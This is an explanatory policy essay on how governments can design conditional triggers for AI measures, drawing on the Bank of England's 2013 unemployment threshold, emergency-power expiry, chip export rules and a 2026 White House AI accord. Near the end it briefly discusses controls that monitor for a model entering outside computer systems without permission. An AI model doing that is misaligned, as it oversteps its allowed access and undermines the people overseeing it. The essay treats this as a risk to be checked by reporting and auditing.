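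Compulsory votes are weaker than they sound, because a legislature that controls its own timetable can always suspend the requirement, though it has to do so in public. Under a US law of 2003, if the trustees of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, project two years in a row that general taxes will soon cover more than 45 per cent of its spending, the president must propose a remedy and Congress must consider it under fast-track procedures. President George W. Bush sent a bill in February 2008. In July the House of Representatives suspended the fast-track procedures for the rest of its term, and the bill never passed.

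A government commits itself to the least when it promises only a public review once a condition is met. For example, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2 per cent target. The governor has to explain the miss and what the Bank is doing about it, but the Bank doesn't have to change interest rates.

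An agency is the best choice to activate an AI measure that depends on expert judgement and must start within days, such as a waiting period for a new model. Introducing a basic income or nationalising a laboratory should need a vote, because both are expensive and hard to undo. Governments can also combine the designs, for example by letting an agency start a waiting period that lapses unless legislators extend it.

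### How a measure ends

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 works roughly like this. Ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but these lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

In March 2020 the government imposed the first English lockdown under a 1984 public health law instead of that Act. The 1984 law gave Parliament longer to respond, and the House of Commons approved the rules on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. Strict conditions on one power do little good if ministers can achieve the same result through another power with looser conditions. A new AI power with careful limits should therefore replace the broader powers that allow the same actions.

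The effect of an expiry date also depends on who can renew it. American presidents can extend a national emergency every year by publishing a notice. Congress can end one by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need two thirds of both houses. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. If the law had required Congress to vote for each renewal, the emergency would have ended the first time Congress didn't do so.

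Unused powers also need an end date. A law passed in 2027 might tie activation to a capability test that every model passes by 2029, which would let a minister in 2032 activate the measure at will. Legislators could avoid this by making the whole law lapse every three or four years unless they renew it with updated conditions.

### What an announcement changes

If a government publishes its conditions, people can prepare for the response. A data-centre company can allow for a waiting period in its loans, and a worker in an exposed occupation knows roughly when extra benefits would start. A rival state can see that preparations to control a laboratory apply only in defined circumstances, which may reduce its alarm, but it can also see how far it can go before anyone responds.

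Companies can design their products around a published limit. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set levels of computing power and data-transfer speed. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which transferred data slowly enough to fall outside the rule, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In 2023 Chinese internet companies expected tighter rules and reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. New rules issued in October 2023 covered both models.

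Announcing a trigger can even help cause the condition that activates the measure. Suppose a government says it will charge firms $20,000 for each dismissal once unemployment reaches 7 per cent. A firm plans to replace its clerks with AI next year, and doing so this year would cost an extra $5,000 per clerk because the software is not ready. The firm can expect to save money by replacing them this year if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the charge will apply by next year. As unemployment approaches 7 per cent, more firms will decide to act early, and their dismissals will push unemployment higher.

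The government could weaken employers' incentive to dismiss workers before the charge is triggered by making it apply to all dismissals since the announcement. For capability tests, it could publish which ability is being tested and the consequences of having it, but keep the questions secret. A regulator could also have the power to designate products just below a limit as covered, as the European Commission can with AI models.

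### The Bank of England's 7 per cent threshold

In 2013 the Bank of England announced a condition that was met much sooner than expected. British unemployment had been around 8 per cent since 2009, and Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank controls, was 0.5 per cent. The Chancellor had asked the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee to assess whether to publish guidance about future rates (HM Treasury, *Chancellor's response to the Monetary Policy Committee's assessment*).

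On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it would not consider raising Bank Rate until unemployment fell to 7 per cent, according to the OBR (2013), Britain's official budget forecaster. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains why it preferred a condition to a date. A date would not have shown how the Bank would react to surprises, and if the Bank had later changed the date, people might have thought it had broken its word. A vague phrase such as "for an extended period" would have told people little.

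The committee called 7 per cent a "threshold" and said explicitly that it was not a "trigger". Once it was reached, the committee would reassess the economy and might or might not raise rates. The committee explained at the time that no single figure can describe the whole economy.

Three "knockouts" could cancel the guidance early:

- The committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 per cent or higher.
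- People's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer consistent with the target.
- The Financial Policy Committee found that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

A separate committee judged the threat to financial stability, so the people who had made the promise did not control every exception to it. A knockout would not have raised rates by itself, since there was no presumption of an immediate increase, according to the Bank's news release (Bank of England, 2013).

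In August the Bank expected unemployment to stay above the 7 per cent threshold until summer 2016, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. The journalist Ed Conway, in *Everything you need to know about today's Inflation Report in three charts*, took the Bank's forecast to mean that unemployment would reach the threshold in late 2016 at the earliest. By November the Bank saw a two-in-five chance that unemployment would reach it in the last quarter of 2014. Professional Adviser reported that another of the Bank's scenarios put the date in the third quarter of 2015.

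Unemployment fell even faster than those forecasts predicted. The Bank's overview of February 2014, reproduced in beSpacific's *Bank of England* (2014), says unemployment had fallen "much more rapidly than expected" and would probably reach 7 per cent by spring. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014), published in May, shows that the rate fell below the threshold in February. That was more than two years earlier than the Bank had forecast in August.

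Employment had grown quickly, but productivity had barely improved, and the committee judged that the economy still had spare capacity. An automatic trigger would have raised rates in 2014 despite that judgement. Central Banking's *Vaguer guidance in vogue as unemployment continues to confound* reports that the committee said in January it saw no immediate need to raise them. In February it issued new guidance based on several indicators, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Interest Rate Hike Delayed as UK Recovery 'Neither Balanced Nor Sustainable'* (2014). Bank Rate did not rise until November 2017, and did not go above 0.5 per cent until August 2018.

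At first, many professionals treated the threshold almost as a trigger. In the survey reported in the committee's November minutes (Bank of England, 2013), most respondents expected a rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7 per cent. By January, respondents had begun to separate the two, expecting unemployment to reach 7 per cent sooner without changing when they expected the first rise (Bank of England, 2014). The separation was less clear in financial markets, which now expected the first rise a few months sooner than they had in December.

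The Bank's reputation still suffered. In June 2014 the MP Pat McFadden compared it to an "unreliable boyfriend" because its signals about rates kept changing. The Bank had done exactly what it promised, but many people thought it had promised more. A government that announces a threshold for AI should say what it will do once the threshold is reached, including that it may do nothing.

A condition also works better than a date when forecasts are wrong. If the Bank had scheduled a review for summer 2016, it would have been two years late. Forecasts of AI progress are far less reliable than forecasts of unemployment, so a review that starts when models reach a stated capability is safer than one planned for 2029.

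### When a promise becomes expensive to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the best policy to announce can differ from the best policy to carry out later. A government might promise to block any model that fails a safety test, hoping companies will take more care. If the country's leading company then fails the test just as a foreign rival releases a similar model, blocking the company's model will hurt the government, and the promise can no longer influence how the company built it. Companies can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause shows that companies face the same pressure to abandon their own promises.

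Putting a promise into law makes it harder to break, but legislators can still change the law. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts, meant to be unpleasant enough to force both parties to agree on a better plan. They did not agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. In April the cuts put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, flights ran late, and Congress passed a remedy within a week. Programmes whose users were less visible had to wait longer. If a slowdown of AI development disrupted a service that millions of people used every day, legislators would probably face similar pressure to make an exception.

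A government can make a promise more believable by promising less. People will more readily believe that a regulator will delay a model for 30 days than that it will halt a whole industry indefinitely. Stating the exceptions in advance, as the Bank did with its knockouts, also helps because people can then tell an exception from a broken promise. But an exception as broad as "unless the national interest requires otherwise" would not commit the government to anything.

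### Do prepared powers invite use and abuse?

Critics often object that officials who are given powers in advance will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen, and they don't promise that everyone would agree on when AI had become dangerous enough to regulate. But they argue that keeping regulators weak is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation, and that elected politicians should supervise regulators instead. They also point out that the measures they recommend, such as reporting rules, model tests and better hiring, give officials little power over anyone. Bullock adds that preparation may also benefit AI companies, because a competent agency can respond more precisely than an unprepared one if the public suddenly demands regulation.

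Another objection is that although an agency can update its rules faster than a legislature can, voters have less influence over it, especially if it may skip the usual public consultation. Winter and Bullock concede that speed conflicts with democratic consent, but they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something very undemocratic, such as taking over AI development in a crisis, because it will have no other workable options.

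The most serious objection, in their view, is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its opponents. They therefore do not propose wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. They cite the dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But in a real emergency, a government might also need to act quickly to cut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model. They suggest a law that would restrict officials to AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

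These replies are good enough for the measures Winter and Bullock recommend, but much less convincing for the powers that a compulsory slowdown or control of a laboratory would require. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to restrain agencies, but the White House cannot be a safeguard against a president who abuses the power. Their argument about consent compares preparation with chaos, so it does not settle whether an agency, a minister or a legislature should make the decision once preparation has succeeded.

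A government would also still have older emergency powers if legislators granted no new ones. In a crisis, a president would use the Defense Production Act or any other existing law, as British ministers used public health law in 2020. A narrow law could be safer. It could, for instance, let an agency stop a named training run for 14 days, require a court to review the order within three days, and forbid the use of older powers for the same purpose. Whether legislators should trust any president with even this much power depends on how likely they think abuse is, and Winter and Bullock are right that the danger grows as AI becomes more capable.

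Some writers would avoid the problem by giving most of the work to private regulators. Winter and Bullock see advantages in this, including flexibility and easier access to experts. But the main proposals still need a government office to license private regulators and remove bad ones, so someone in government would keep the final say.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums it up as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White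 House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The accord now has deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House announced.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
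| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a first meeting of an independent board committee |

These are all calendar dates, and as of early December the accord had no public trigger. The announcement does not state what a company must do if its controls detect a model entering computer systems without permission, which the controls are supposed to monitor for, among other things.

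Officials were already making the kind of judgement a trigger would require. At the same meeting, they repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects digital secrets, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They published no standard for what would count as such a threat. The accord could gain a useful trigger by adding one rule. A company whose model enters an outside system without permission would have to tell the government within 72 hours and keep that model offline until the auditor has reported.

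### Who would check a condition between states?

When states agree to act on a condition, someone has to establish that it has been met. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. AI adds a difficulty because the country that first builds a dangerous model knows the most about it and has the most to lose by disclosing it. A rival might suspect the truth but be unable to prove it without revealing its own spies.

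Negotiators can let each country's intelligence services, joint inspectors or an international body judge whether the conditions have been met. Intelligence services can begin at once, but the other country will not trust their findings. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models to confirm a capability. An international body would need experts whom both countries accepted, and a voting rule that prevented either country from blocking a finding it disliked.

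The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came with a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that no veto could block. Under the UN resolution that endorsed the agreement, any participant could declare that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and they considered the sanctions restored a month later. The rule prevented a deadlock in the Council, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as invalid.

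The United States and China have not got that far on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

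Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. While in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Days later, on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when they would apply.

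Trump may also find it harder to deliver what he promises. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks Trump became less able to do so when Democrats won both houses of Congress. In the week of the summit, his administration also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to American AI chips, which gives Beijing less reason to open its laboratories to inspection.

By early December neither government had published a capability threshold, a planned response to crossing one, or a way to check whether one had been crossed. The incident channel comes closest to a trigger, since a serious incident is supposed to lead to a warning. But the public accounts do not define "serious", so each government can decide whether to warn the other, and the one whose laboratory caused the incident will have the strongest reason to stay silent.
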